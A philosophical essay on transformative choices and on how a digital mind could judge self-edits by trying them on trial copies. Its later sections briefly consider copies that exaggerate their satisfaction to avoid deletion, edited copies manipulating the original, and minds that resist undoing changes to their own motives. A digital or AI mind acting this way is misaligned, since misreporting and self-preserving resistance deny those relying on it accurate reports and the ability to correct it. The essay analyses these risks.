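The philosopher Sarah Moss objects, as Pettigrew explains her view, that a probability can justify a choice only if it amounts to knowledge. Someone might hear that 0.7 per cent of living people will die within a year and conclude that Pettigrew has a 0.7 per cent chance of dying. They don't know this, because he was 35 and male, and the rate for such people may be quite different. A person considering adoption faces the same problem with statistics about how much parents value parenthood, because adoptive parents, gay fathers and people with a similar network of family and friends may all value it differently from parents in general.

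In Pettigrew's example, the choice of group can reverse the advice. Suppose that among parents like the chooser, 20 per cent value parenthood at -12 and 70 per cent at 3. The expected value is then 0.7 instead of -0.8, and she should have the child. If she can't tell which group's figures apply to her, the advice depends on which decision theory for vague probabilities she uses. Some theories permit any option that is best on at least one of the candidate figures, so she may do either. Others permit only an option that is best on all of them, which rules out both.

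Moss's worry is a precise version of Paul's doubt about which similarities matter. But it seems too strict as a condition on rational choice. A patient who uses a clinical trial to decide whether to have an operation can't rule out that people more like her did worse, yet few would call her irrational.

There is also a dispute about whether testimony can convey more than a number. Mathony and Messerli cite the philosopher Yuri Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like and Testimony* (2019) for the idea that people can learn what an experience is like from others as well as by having it themselves. If so, a parent's detailed account would give the chooser something to imagine from, and imagination and surrogation would no longer be competing methods. This is hard to believe for durian but easier for parenthood, much of which consists of familiar things such as broken sleep, worry and affection.

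### A test with forecasting studies

If Paul is right that transformative experiences are especially hard to imagine, people should be especially bad at forecasting how they will feel about them. Mathony and Messerli tested this with the 84 studies in Levine and colleagues' meta-analysis. They classed a study as transformative if the event was both new in kind and likely to change preferences, as a serious disease might be, and as non-transformative if it was neither, like a football game. They excluded studies that asked about particular emotions instead of general happiness (about 30 per cent of the total) and studies whose results mixed the two kinds of event.

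Four transformative studies remained, with 926 participants, and 44 others, with 4,104. The average effect size, weighted by the number of participants, was 0.71 for the transformative studies and 0.70 for the others, a difference far from significant. On a further test, the two averages were close enough to count as equal. Mathony and Messerli conclude that the result falsifies Paul's main argument, though their closing paragraph adds the condition that they have measured the right things.

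Four studies can't establish that the averages are equal. Mathony and Messerli's test has 2,367 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of separate observations, and 48 studies could not supply nearly that many. The test must therefore have counted participants as separate observations, although all the participants in a study share one effect size. The published figures imply that effect sizes varied between studies by roughly 0.3 in the transformative group and 0.5 in the other. If we count studies instead of participants, the 0.01 difference between the averages has a margin of error of about 0.4. Forecasts of transformative experiences could be much worse or much better than other forecasts, and this comparison would probably miss it.

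Mathony and Messerli also ignored the sign of each effect, so an underestimate counted the same as an overestimate of equal size. This stops opposite errors in different studies from cancelling, but it raises both averages, because even a study of people who forecast perfectly will show a small gap by chance, which counts as error in either direction. It also hides the direction of the errors, which a chooser would want to know. If people exaggerate how happy a football win will make them and underestimate how well they will cope with an illness, the two forecasts need opposite corrections.

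The happiness ratings are also open to Levine and colleagues' objection to questions about general happiness. If much of the error in both groups comes from forecasters misreading the question, the groups' averages will be similar however badly people imagine transformative experiences. Mathony and Messerli reply that they are only comparing the groups, so it doesn't matter whether the impact bias is real. That is true of a bias that adds the same amount to each group, but a large shared error still makes a real difference harder to detect.

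Paul's argument is also about individuals, and an average gap can hide their errors. A better test would follow the same people through a transformative event and an ordinary one, and compare how closely each person's forecasts matched their later ratings for both events.

So the study doesn't settle Paul's claim about imagination. Even if its result is right, it gives little reason to rely on imagination, since both groups made considerable errors, with an effect size of 0.7.

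### "I'll be glad I did it"

Suppose the forecasting problem is solved, and a person knows that she will be glad of a choice if she makes it. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman asks when this is a reason to make the choice. She starts with a good example of such reasoning. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works, and concludes that she should work.

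The same reasoning fails in other cases. A drug might warp someone's perception so that she makes terrible choices and is delighted with them, but her future delight is no reason to take it. Harman sets such cases aside because the later gladness would be unreasonable. Her harder example is a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that she would love the child and would not wish it away, and her gladness that the child exists would be reasonable. Yet she should wait until she is older.

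The reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. If you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something and be in no worse a position to judge, you should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with more evidence, you will reasonably think rain 80 per cent likely, you should think so today.

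Harman argues that the principle fails for desires even if it holds for beliefs. Beliefs aim at the truth, which doesn't change between the two times, but what it is reasonable to prefer can change because it depends partly on whom one loves and who one has become. The mother's love makes it reasonable for her to be glad that she conceived. The fourteen-year-old has no child to love yet, so she can't justify the same preference by the fact that she will reasonably have it later.

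The girl will also be glad if she waits and has a different child in her twenties, so the same reasoning supports both choices. But that doesn't fully explain what is wrong with it. If being glad either way made either choice reasonable, it would be reasonable for her to conceive at fourteen, and Harman thinks it isn't. She also can't just choose whatever would make her gladder. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and only just manages. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would be intensely glad of the child if she had it, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does.

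Harman's other main example is more controversial. Hearing parents decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby, and twenty years later they are glad, because they love the person their child has become. Harman thinks they should have chosen the implant, since she takes being deaf to be more limiting than being hearing. Many deaf people would reject that premise, but the example of the fourteen-year-old doesn't depend on it.

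Harman thinks future gladness is still usually good evidence for a choice. For example, she will be glad that she worked on her paper because working was the better option. The evidence loses its force if the gladness would be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from attachment to someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Applying this list takes some independent idea of which option is better and where the gladness comes from, which a report of gladness can't provide alone.

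Harman's example of the Army Reserves is the closest to a value edit. A woman who likes her laziness and her habit of challenging authority knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value being so. Harman thinks the woman's future approval gives her no good reason to enlist. If digital minds are like people in this respect, which is an inference, a copy that cares less about its research after an edit might be glad of the edit mainly because it no longer minds what it has lost.

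### Whose values should count

Rejecting Harman's principle leaves open what a person should do when their values will change. In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), Krister Bykvist considers someone deciding whether to marry who knows that they will prefer to be single if they marry, and married if they stay single. Bykvist argues that how a person would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant to what would be prudent.

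To see what follows, suppose, with invented numbers, that the man would rate marriage 4 and single life 6 as a husband, and marriage 7 and single life 3 as a bachelor. He should ignore the 6 and the 7, because they rate lives he would not be leading. That leaves the 4 he would give marriage while married and the 3 he would give single life while single, so he should marry, although he will then wish he had stayed single.

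This is an attractive way to handle a choice between two sets of regrets. But as a complete rule, it would favour any change, such as becoming a vampire, that left a person pleased enough with the result, however strongly he objects to it now.

Pettigrew gives the present a share of the decision. In a blog post on his book, Pettigrew describes a person as a collective made up of past, present and future selves with different values. When the person chooses, she should act on an average of these values,

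$$U=\alpha_{\text{past}}U_{\text{past}}+\alpha_{\text{present}}U_{\text{present}}+\alpha_{\text{future}}U_{\text{future}},$$

where each $U$ is the value that one of her selves gives to an option and the weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. He averages values but not beliefs. If someone decides for a group using her own best estimate of the facts, nobody in the group has grounds to complain, because they all want the truth. They do have grounds to complain if she uses only her own values.

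One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a conservation officer and a police officer. She would find police work frustrating with her present values, because it leaves little room for self-direction. But she knows people tend to take on values that suit their jobs. After some years in the police she would value conformity more, and the job would suit her slightly better than conservation work would suit her now. The ratings below are invented to fit the case.

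| | Conservation officer | Police officer |
|---|---|---|
| Past self's rating | 6 | 3 |
| Present self's rating | 7 | 4 |
| Future self's rating, after years in that job | 7 | 8 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Average with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 |

With equal weights she should choose conservation, and with most of the weight on the future she should join the police. The formula gives no answer until someone chooses the weights, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to that choice. But it does separate disagreements about the weights from disagreements about how each job would turn out.

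The average makes sense only if the selves use the same scale. Some philosophers deny that we can compare one person's values with another's, or one self's with a later self's, and Pettigrew spends a chapter on the problem. If an 8 from the future police officer means what a 7 means to Aneri now, the last average for police work falls from 7.1 to 6.3 and the advice reverses, even if every rating is sincere. Pettigrew also admits that his method can give different advice depending on how much detail one uses to describe the outcomes. He proposes including enough detail to cover everything that any of the selves cares about.

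A person can give some weight to their present values and still welcome some changes to them. Pettigrew's character Giang takes everything seriously and regards joking as a waste of time, but he would like to care a little less about seriousness. He expects that spending more time with his friend Gail would have that effect. He already wants the change, so he is in a better position than Aneri, who would approve only later.

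The same problem arises when a government nudges people, steering their choices without forbidding any option. One test of a nudge is whether the people it steers judge it legitimate. But Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein worry that people may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Pettigrew takes up this concern and looks for a better test in his theory of averaged selves.

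### When a trial changes the people in it

Paul and Healy argue in *Transformative Treatments* that a randomised trial can't always settle such questions if the treatment changes what people want.

In one thought experiment, psychologists ask students what they think of vampires and then have a vampire bite half of them, chosen at random. Later, all the bitten students report richer lives and say they would never go back, while the others feel as they did before. The bite replaced the bitten students' human preferences with a vampire's, so the researchers should not conclude that these students had always wanted to be vampires without knowing it.

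A more realistic trial would randomly assign students to a course in introductory economics. Researchers have studied whether learning economics makes people more selfish. Suppose the students who take the course become more selfish, and many of them say their earlier lives were full of irrational decisions. The course may have indoctrinated them, or it may have helped them see what they had wanted all along. Both explanations predict the same difference between the groups, so the trial can't distinguish them. Measuring selfishness beforehand, and randomising separately among the more and less selfish students, would show more precisely who changes, but not which explanation is correct.

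Asking the students doesn't settle the question either, because those who say the course made them more rational may be indoctrinated, and those who say it changed them may be embarrassed about their former opinions. Paul and Healy think such testimony can alert a researcher that a treatment may have replaced people's preferences, but can't show that it did.

Paul and Healy add that the untreated group stops being a proper comparison. If researchers replaced the treated students with strangers before asking the questions, the trial would be worthless. In their view, a transformative treatment does something like replace people's psychological selves, although they remain the same people in the ordinary sense.

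This goes too far if it means the trial reveals nothing. The trial would still show that the course made students answer more selfishly, and by how much. But their satisfaction would not prove that the course was good for them by their own standards. The pattern of change can also be some evidence about its cause. If a treatment brings out hidden preferences, people should differ in what it brings out, so if everyone ends up wanting the same thing, whatever they wanted before, the treatment is more likely to have replaced their preferences.

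The paroxetine trial described earlier leaves a similar question open. The drug may have given patients new traits or released traits that depression had suppressed, and random assignment doesn't distinguish the two.

Trials compare groups because nobody can observe the same person both with and without a treatment, and no person has an exact duplicate. A digital mind that copied itself would have an exact duplicate, so it could compare the edited copy directly with itself. If it edited the copy's values, it would know that the edit had replaced a preference, because it had designed the edit to do so. If it edited the copy's mood, it might not know whether the copy's values had changed too. These are inferences from Paul and Healy's argument, which is about humans.

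## What a trial copy's report would and would not show

Writers on digital minds have suggested testing changes on copies since at least 2010, usually in a sentence or two. The clearest example is in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes about people who exist as software. Someone who wonders whether meditation would help them could make a copy of themselves, which might meditate for several years while running faster than usual. If the copy liked the results, the original could take up meditation too. A footnote discusses why the copy would cooperate, but the post doesn't address how good a reason the copy's satisfaction would be for the original to meditate.

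Nobody has run such a trial, so every conclusion about the original and its trial copy is an inference from people and language models.

### Why a copy should predict better than a stranger

A copy should react much more like the original than a stranger would, so in the model of surrogation the correlation between their reactions, $r$, should be close to 1. It would fall a little short because the copy's month would contain events and conversations that the original's life after the edit would not. Suppose $r$ is 0.95 and the other numbers stay as they were, so that reactions typically differ from the average by 15 points on a 100-point scale and a single rating is off by about 10. The mean squared error of one copy's report is then

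$$225\times 0.05\times 2+100=122.5,$$

which is a typical error of about 11 points. An unrelated stranger's report has an error of 23.5 points in the same model, and imagination has one of 25.

Differences between the copy and the original contribute only 22.5 of the 122.5. The rest is noise from choosing a number carelessly or misremembering, and the original can remove most of it by asking the copy more often. If the copy gave 40 ratings at random moments, about as many as each dialysis patient gave, and the errors in those ratings were independent, the typical error would fall to 5 points.

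*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future society in which ems, software emulations of particular human brains, routinely learn from their copies. Hanson expects young ems to get a good picture of their own future by watching older copies in the same jobs, and groups of copies to coach their members using statistics from one another's lives. He adds that teams may develop their own cultures, which would make the statistics less useful. Copies can therefore drift apart even if nobody edits them, so $r$ would fall as the copy's life diverged from the one the original was going to lead.

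### An error that the copy and the original share

The surrogation experiments scored each forecast against the forecaster's own later rating. A copy could do almost perfectly on that measure and still mislead the original. Suppose that life after the mood edit feels like a 60 out of 100, but the edit also makes a mind rate a 60 as an 80. The copy reports 80, and the original adopts the edit and later reports 80 too. The forecast looks exact, but both ratings are 20 points too high.

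With human surrogates, some errors of this kind would vary from person to person and show up as disagreement. The copy and the original would make the same error for the same reason, so their agreement couldn't reveal it. If $c$ is the size of this shared misdescription, the error against the feeling itself is

$$\text{mean squared error}=v(1-r)\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right)+\frac{e}{n}+c^2.$$

The number of copies, $n$, doesn't affect the last term. The table below gives the typical error for one copy and for ten copies that live through the month separately.

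| Shared misdescription ($c$) | One copy | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 14.9 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| 20 | 22.9 | 20.6 |
| 25 | 27.3 | 25.4 |

One copy loses its advantage over imagination when $c$ reaches about 22 points, and using ten copies only raises that limit to between 24 and 25. Even that gain depends on the copies having somewhat different months, because exact copies in identical conditions would give identical answers.

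This comparison assumes that imagination's error of 25 points is also its error against the feeling. Researchers can only measure that error against ratings, so the figure is wrong if the ratings are wrong, and the effect on the comparison depends on whether the forecast is too low or too high. Suppose the edit inflates ratings and the original's forecast is 20 points below the rating it would later give, as the women's forecasts of their speed dates were too low. Part of the 20-point gap then comes from the inflated rating, so imagination is more accurate than it appears, and the copy loses its advantage when $c$ is only about 13 points. If the original's forecast is too high instead, the copy remains more accurate than imagination however much the edit inflates ratings.

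Some errors that the original and the copy share in rating their experience do not affect the decision. If the original has always rated its months one point too high on its ten-point scale, and the copy does the same, the original's 5 and the copy's 8 are both a point too high, and the difference between them is still 3. Only errors that the edit adds can mislead the original in this comparison.

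An edit could add error to the copy's rating in several ways. It might change what the copy means by a number, which could make the rating too low as well as too high. For example, a copy that feels good every day may come to think of that as ordinary and call it a 5, which would be too low. The edit might also affect the answer more directly than the feeling. In one small language model, inserting a concept made the model lean towards "yes" on unrelated questions as much as on the question about the insertion. Or the copy, knowing that it has had a mood edit and believing that such edits make minds happier, might partly report that belief. Former colostomy patients seem to have relied on their beliefs in this way when they recalled life with a colostomy.

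To check for the first two problems, the original could use the method researchers applied to lung patients and diabetics. The original and the copy would both rate the same list of other people's situations. If the copy rated everything higher by the same amount, the edit probably changed how the copy used the scale. This comparison would be cleaner than the one with patients, because the copy and the original would differ only in the edit and the month. It would still miss a change that affected only how the copy rated its own life.

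### The copy's unusual month

The conditions of a month-long trial could change a copy's rating regardless of what the edit did. The copy would know that it was the tester and expect questions about its feelings, and it might have set aside the original's usual duties. It might also dislike being a temporary copy, since Cold Takes' *Imagining Yourself as a Digital Person* mentions that some people can't see why anyone would accept such a life.

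A second copy would help separate these effects. The original could make two copies, edit one, and tell neither which it was. If the unedited copy rated its month 6.5 and the edited copy 8, half of the edited copy's three-point rise over the original's usual 5 would have come from the circumstances or from expecting to feel better. The unedited copy would serve the same purpose as the placebo group in a drug trial, although the edited copy might notice its edit.

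A month may also be too short, as it would have been for the colostomy patients. A copy of a digital mind could run faster and so live longer before the original had to decide. Hanson takes a thousand times human speed as typical for an em, and at that speed the copy would live a year in less than nine hours. But if a human colleague took ten minutes to answer a message, the copy would wait about a week of its own time for the reply. It would have to spend the trial alone or among other fast minds, and its report would describe that life instead of the original's.

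The copy would also have a stake in its answer. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a mind that tries modifications on thousands or even millions of copies, tests each copy over an extended period, and deletes those whose modifications prove harmful or neutral. A copy in that scheme that reported feeling no different would risk deletion, so if it wanted to go on existing, it would have a strong reason to report an improvement.

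Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects competition to favour groups of emulations whose members accept deletion for the sake of the group. Such copies would have less reason to exaggerate in their reports. Cold Takes suggests that digital people could judge how cooperative a copy would be by examining their own state of mind, since the copy would share it. That works for a copy sent to try meditation, at least at the start. But an edited copy may no longer share that state of mind when it reports, so the original would know only that it would have answered honestly before the edit.

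The post also suggests giving the copy a pleasant retirement after the experiment as compensation. If the original promised this before the trial, regardless of what the copy later reported, the copy would have one less motive to give a flattering answer.

Suppose the original tests 100 edits on 100 copies and adopts the one with the highest rating, but all 100 edits would make it feel equally good. With the numbers above, the best rating will be about 26 points too high by luck alone. The original can correct this by giving the winning edit to a fresh copy and using only the second rating. This doesn't help when the edit itself inflates ratings, because the second copy's rating will be inflated too. If even one of the 100 edits makes minds describe themselves as blissful without making them feel much better, that edit is likely to win. Choosing the highest rating favours the edits with the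 largest $c$, so the winning copy's report becomes less trustworthy as the number of edits grows.

### How much weight to give the report

If the original gave the copy's report a weight of one fifth, as Walsh and Ayton's students did when they also had a description, its forecast for the month would rise only from 6 to 6.4, which would probably be too cautious.

In the model, the best weight on a report depends on how its mean squared error compares with imagination's. If the errors are independent, the weight on one copy's report should be

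$$\frac{625}{625+122.5}=0.84.$$

With that weight, the original's forecast would rise to about 7.7. If the original allows for a shared misdescription of 15 points, the weight falls to 0.64 and the forecast to 7.3. A weight of one fifth would be right only if the original expected a misdescription of about 49 points, nearly half the scale. An edit could conceivably distort reports that badly, as mania might, but the original would need some evidence of it.

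The original couldn't dismiss its own copy's report by claiming to be special. It would be more likely to object that the edit had made the copy's report unreliable. That is a good reason to check the copy's judgement before taking its advice. It is a weaker reason to go back to imagining how the edit would feel, because forecasts from imagination also have large errors, and nobody has experience of such an edit to draw on.

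### The mood edit

If the mood-edited copy gave ratings at random moments, an unedited copy supplied a baseline, and neither copy's future depended on its answers, an average of 8 would be good evidence that the original would also feel much better after the edit. The original would have better evidence than a healthy person who hears from dialysis patients, because the copy was the same as the original before the edit, while the patients may have been unusually cheerful before they fell ill.

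A month's average rating leaves out the range of the days. The original might rate its days from 3 to 7. After the edit, the copy might rate its days from 6 to 10, or rate every day 8 whatever happened, and the month would average 8 either way. The neurologist who refused to turn up his patient's electrode was worried about this kind of loss of range. The copy's ratings for days when something went wrong would show which change had occurred. They would be more useful than the copy's opinion about its range, since a mind that no longer feels bad days may not remember how much they used to matter.

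Asking the copy for ratings can also change the feelings it is rating, as seemed to happen in language models. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. If the trial copy did this, the original could leave it undisturbed for the month, then restore a random sample of the saved states and question those. The questions might still affect each answer, but not the rest of the month.

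The copy's report is much weaker evidence that its judgement is intact. A copy with poor judgement would have to use that judgement to assess itself, and it would feel well as it did. In Leentjens's case, the patient's conduct revealed his poor judgement.

There is also some reason to expect an edit to cause damage. Shulman considers experiments on emulations that mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, and thinks most would leave the emulations cognitively impaired or mentally ill. He gives no data, and he has in mind a broad search for more productive workers. A modest change to one mind's usual mood might be much safer. Still, if impairment is common and impaired copies often feel fine, a copy's report that it feels fine does little to rule out impairment.

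Tests with known answers would show more than the copy's own report. Suppose the original and the edited copy proofread the same papers, in which a colleague has hidden 100 mistakes. If the original finds 70 and the copy finds 45, the edit has probably made the copy less careful, even if the copy says it has never worked better. Two people could differ by that much for many reasons, but the original and its copy should have scored about the same before the edit.

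Such tests work best if the copy doesn't recognise them. Hanson expects ems in unusual situations to suspect they are in a simulation, and therefore to be especially loyal and reliable. A trial copy would know it was on trial, so it might be more careful for a month than an edited original would be for the rest of its life. Planting mistakes in its ordinary work to see whether it catches them would give a fairer picture than an examination.

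A copy may also feel better because it believes something false. Sotala gives the example of an upload, a human mind moved into software, that might deal with its stress about friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are always alive. It could rate its mood accurately and honestly, and if asked, it would sincerely say that its friends were well. The original could check this answer against what it knows. A more subtle false belief, such as too high an opinion of the research, would be harder to catch, but the original could compare the copy's forecasts with what later happened, or ask it to estimate odds that the original had also estimated.

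The mood edit might also change the copy's values. Steering a language model with an emotion pattern changed which activities it chose, so a lasting lift in mood might change what the copy thinks worth doing. To test this, the original, the edited copy and an unedited copy could each choose between the same few hundred pairs of activities. If the edited copy's choices differed from the original's much more than the unedited copy's did, the edit would have changed the copy's preferences, and the original would have to ask whether it wanted that change.

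### The value edit

If the value edit works at all, the copy will mind the slow progress of its research less, and it will probably be more satisfied with its month than the original was with its own. The original can predict this without making a copy.

A report that was likely whether or not the edit was good is weak evidence that it was. Suppose the original thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it would endorse the edit if it fully understood the effects. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the copy would be satisfied 95 per cent of the time if the original would endorse the edit and 90 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. A satisfied report then raises the probability of endorsement from 50 per cent to only 51, while a dissatisfied report lowers it to 33. A bad report on a value edit therefore deserves much more attention than a good one, because the copy is unhappy with its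 life even when judging it by values chosen to make that life easier.

The original can still learn something about the feeling from the rating. A copy that rates its month 8 probably feels better than the original, which rates its own 5, and the original may already care about feeling better. But it also needs to know what it would lose in exchange, and for that it needs a description of the month.

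The table gives invented figures for a month with 160 free hours. The original values an hour on the project at 3 and any other hour at 1, while the copy values an hour on the project at 1 and any other hour at 2.

| | The original's month | The copy's month |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the project | 120 | 40 |
| Other hours | 40 | 120 |
| Worth by the original's values | 400 | 240 |
| Worth by the copy's values | 200 | 280 |

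The copy and the original each prefer their own month. The copy's 280 can't be compared with the original's 400, since nothing ensures that the two sets of values use the same unit. But they can agree on the hours, and the original can judge these by its present values. It may decide that an extra three points of mood isn't worth losing 80 hours of research. If it already wished it cared less about the project, like Pettigrew's character who wanted to be less serious, it may be glad to see the hours fall.

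The record could also contain surprises. Perhaps the copy answered a friend whom the original had ignored for a year, and the friendship revived. The original can value that now without trusting the copy's new values. The copy might also have missed a deadline that a colleague was relying on. It could leave this out of its account without being dishonest, because people tend to mention what matters to them. The woman who spent her days pressing the button of her pain stimulator needed her family to notice what she was neglecting. The original should therefore read the copy's log and letters as well as its summary.

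The copy might also give an argument for caring less about the project, such as that another team has already solved its central problem. The original can check this, and if it is true, it is a reason to care less whoever points it out. If the copy says only that it no longer minds, it has described the edit, which the original already knew about. In Cold Takes, digital people also use copies to study philosophical questions and summarise their findings to the original. These copies can bring back reasons because they change their minds by studying and discussing, whereas an edited copy may have changed its mind without having a reason to.

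Even good arguments from the copy call for some care, because it would remember which appeals have worked on the original and could be very persuasive. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that people could use exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses and refine attacks on every other copy. They are describing hostile outsiders, but an edited copy might use the same knowledge if it wanted the original to share its new values.

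Offering the copy a way back wouldn't solve the problem either. In another footnote, Cold Takes describes a hypothetical experiment in which New Yorkers are paid to make copies that move to Chicago, and any copy that wishes it had stayed can replace itself with another copy of the New York version. The number that went back would be good evidence about life in Chicago, because moving there presumably leaves most of a person's values unchanged. After a value edit, few copies would want to go back even if the edit was bad. Bostrom and Shulman describe the risk that a mind fails to foresee the drawbacks of changing its own motives and then becomes unwilling to reverse the change, because the new motives lead it to preserve them. Sotala similarly says that a mind that has altered itself to feel as if its goals were met may no longer want to repair itself.

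Trying the edit on a copy avoids the worst of this, because only the copy becomes unwilling to go back and the original keeps its old motives. But the copy's refusal to go back gives the original almost no evidence in favour of the edit.

A copy could also be unhappy and still approve of the edit. Bostrom and Shulman argue that people should avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even minds that would approve of having been created, because a designer could engineer the approval. Similarly, a value edit could produce a copy that rated its month 3 but warmly recommended the edit, perhaps because it now thought comfort unimportant. In this case the rating would be more useful than the recommendation.

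### Who should judge the edit

The published proposal closest to the original's situation is one line in a list of safeguards by Bostrom and Shulman. They suggest that earlier saved states of a digital mind could observe the effects of a later modification and then approve or veto it. The original is in effect such an earlier state. Bostrom and Shulman, who offer all their propositions tentatively, don't say what the earlier state should look at or how far it should believe the modified mind's reports about itself.

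An earlier state of the mind can judge conduct well, and it applies values that the edit hasn't touched. It can't feel what the edited mind feels, so for a mood edit it would still need the copy's ratings. It might also veto changes that every later version of the mind would be glad of. Whether that is a fault depends on how much weight the present self deserves, and Pettigrew and Harman disagree about that.

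Observing the edited copy closely for a month would take up much of the original's time, but the original could send an unedited copy to do it. Hanson describes a related device, in which two ems each put a temporary copy into a sealed "safe". The first em's copy shows the second's some private information, and only a single yes or no comes out, so the first em can prove that the second would agree if it knew the secret. This works because the copy inside still judges as its original would. An unedited observer's yes or no would likewise show the original what it would have judged itself. A yes from the value-edited copy would not, because the edit changed the values that produced it.

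Shulman relies even less on what copies say. To find out what an emulation's copies are loyal to, he proposes exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. These methods suit questions about values and judgement, where conduct is better evidence than self-report. Inspection helps less with feelings unless someone already knows which patterns in the software go with which feelings, and learning that would probably require asking the emulated mind.

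The original would do best to ask the copy many narrow questions and trust some answers more than others. All the table's entries, for both edits, are inferences from evidence about people and, to a lesser extent, language models.

| Question for the copy | How far to trust the answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel at this moment? | A long way, after either edit | The copy and the original react alike, though the edit may have changed how the copy uses the scale |
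| How did your worst days feel? | A long way, if the copy rated them at the time | The ratings show whether a mood edit has flattened its feelings, which its memory may not |
| How would you feel without the edit? | Very little | Dialysis patients seem to have overestimated how happy they would be if healthy, and the original can supply its own ratings |
| Is your judgement as good as it was? | Very little after a mood edit, somewhat more after a value edit | The copy would use the judgement in question, so shared tests are better evidence |
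| Has anything else about you changed? | Partly | The copy may describe the intended change and miss side effects, which choices between the same options could reveal |
| What did you do this month? | A long way | The original can check the answer against a log |
| What did you neglect? | Less | The copy may not notice neglecting things that it no longer cares about |
| Will it still feel like this in a year? | Little | A month may be too short for adaptation or for slow damage to appear |
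| Are you glad you had the edit? | Somewhat after a mood edit, hardly at all after a value edit | A value edit makes gladness likely whether or not the change was a good one |
| Should I have it too? | Only as far as the copy's reasons persuade the original by its present values | The answer is advice, and the edit may have changed what the adviser wants |
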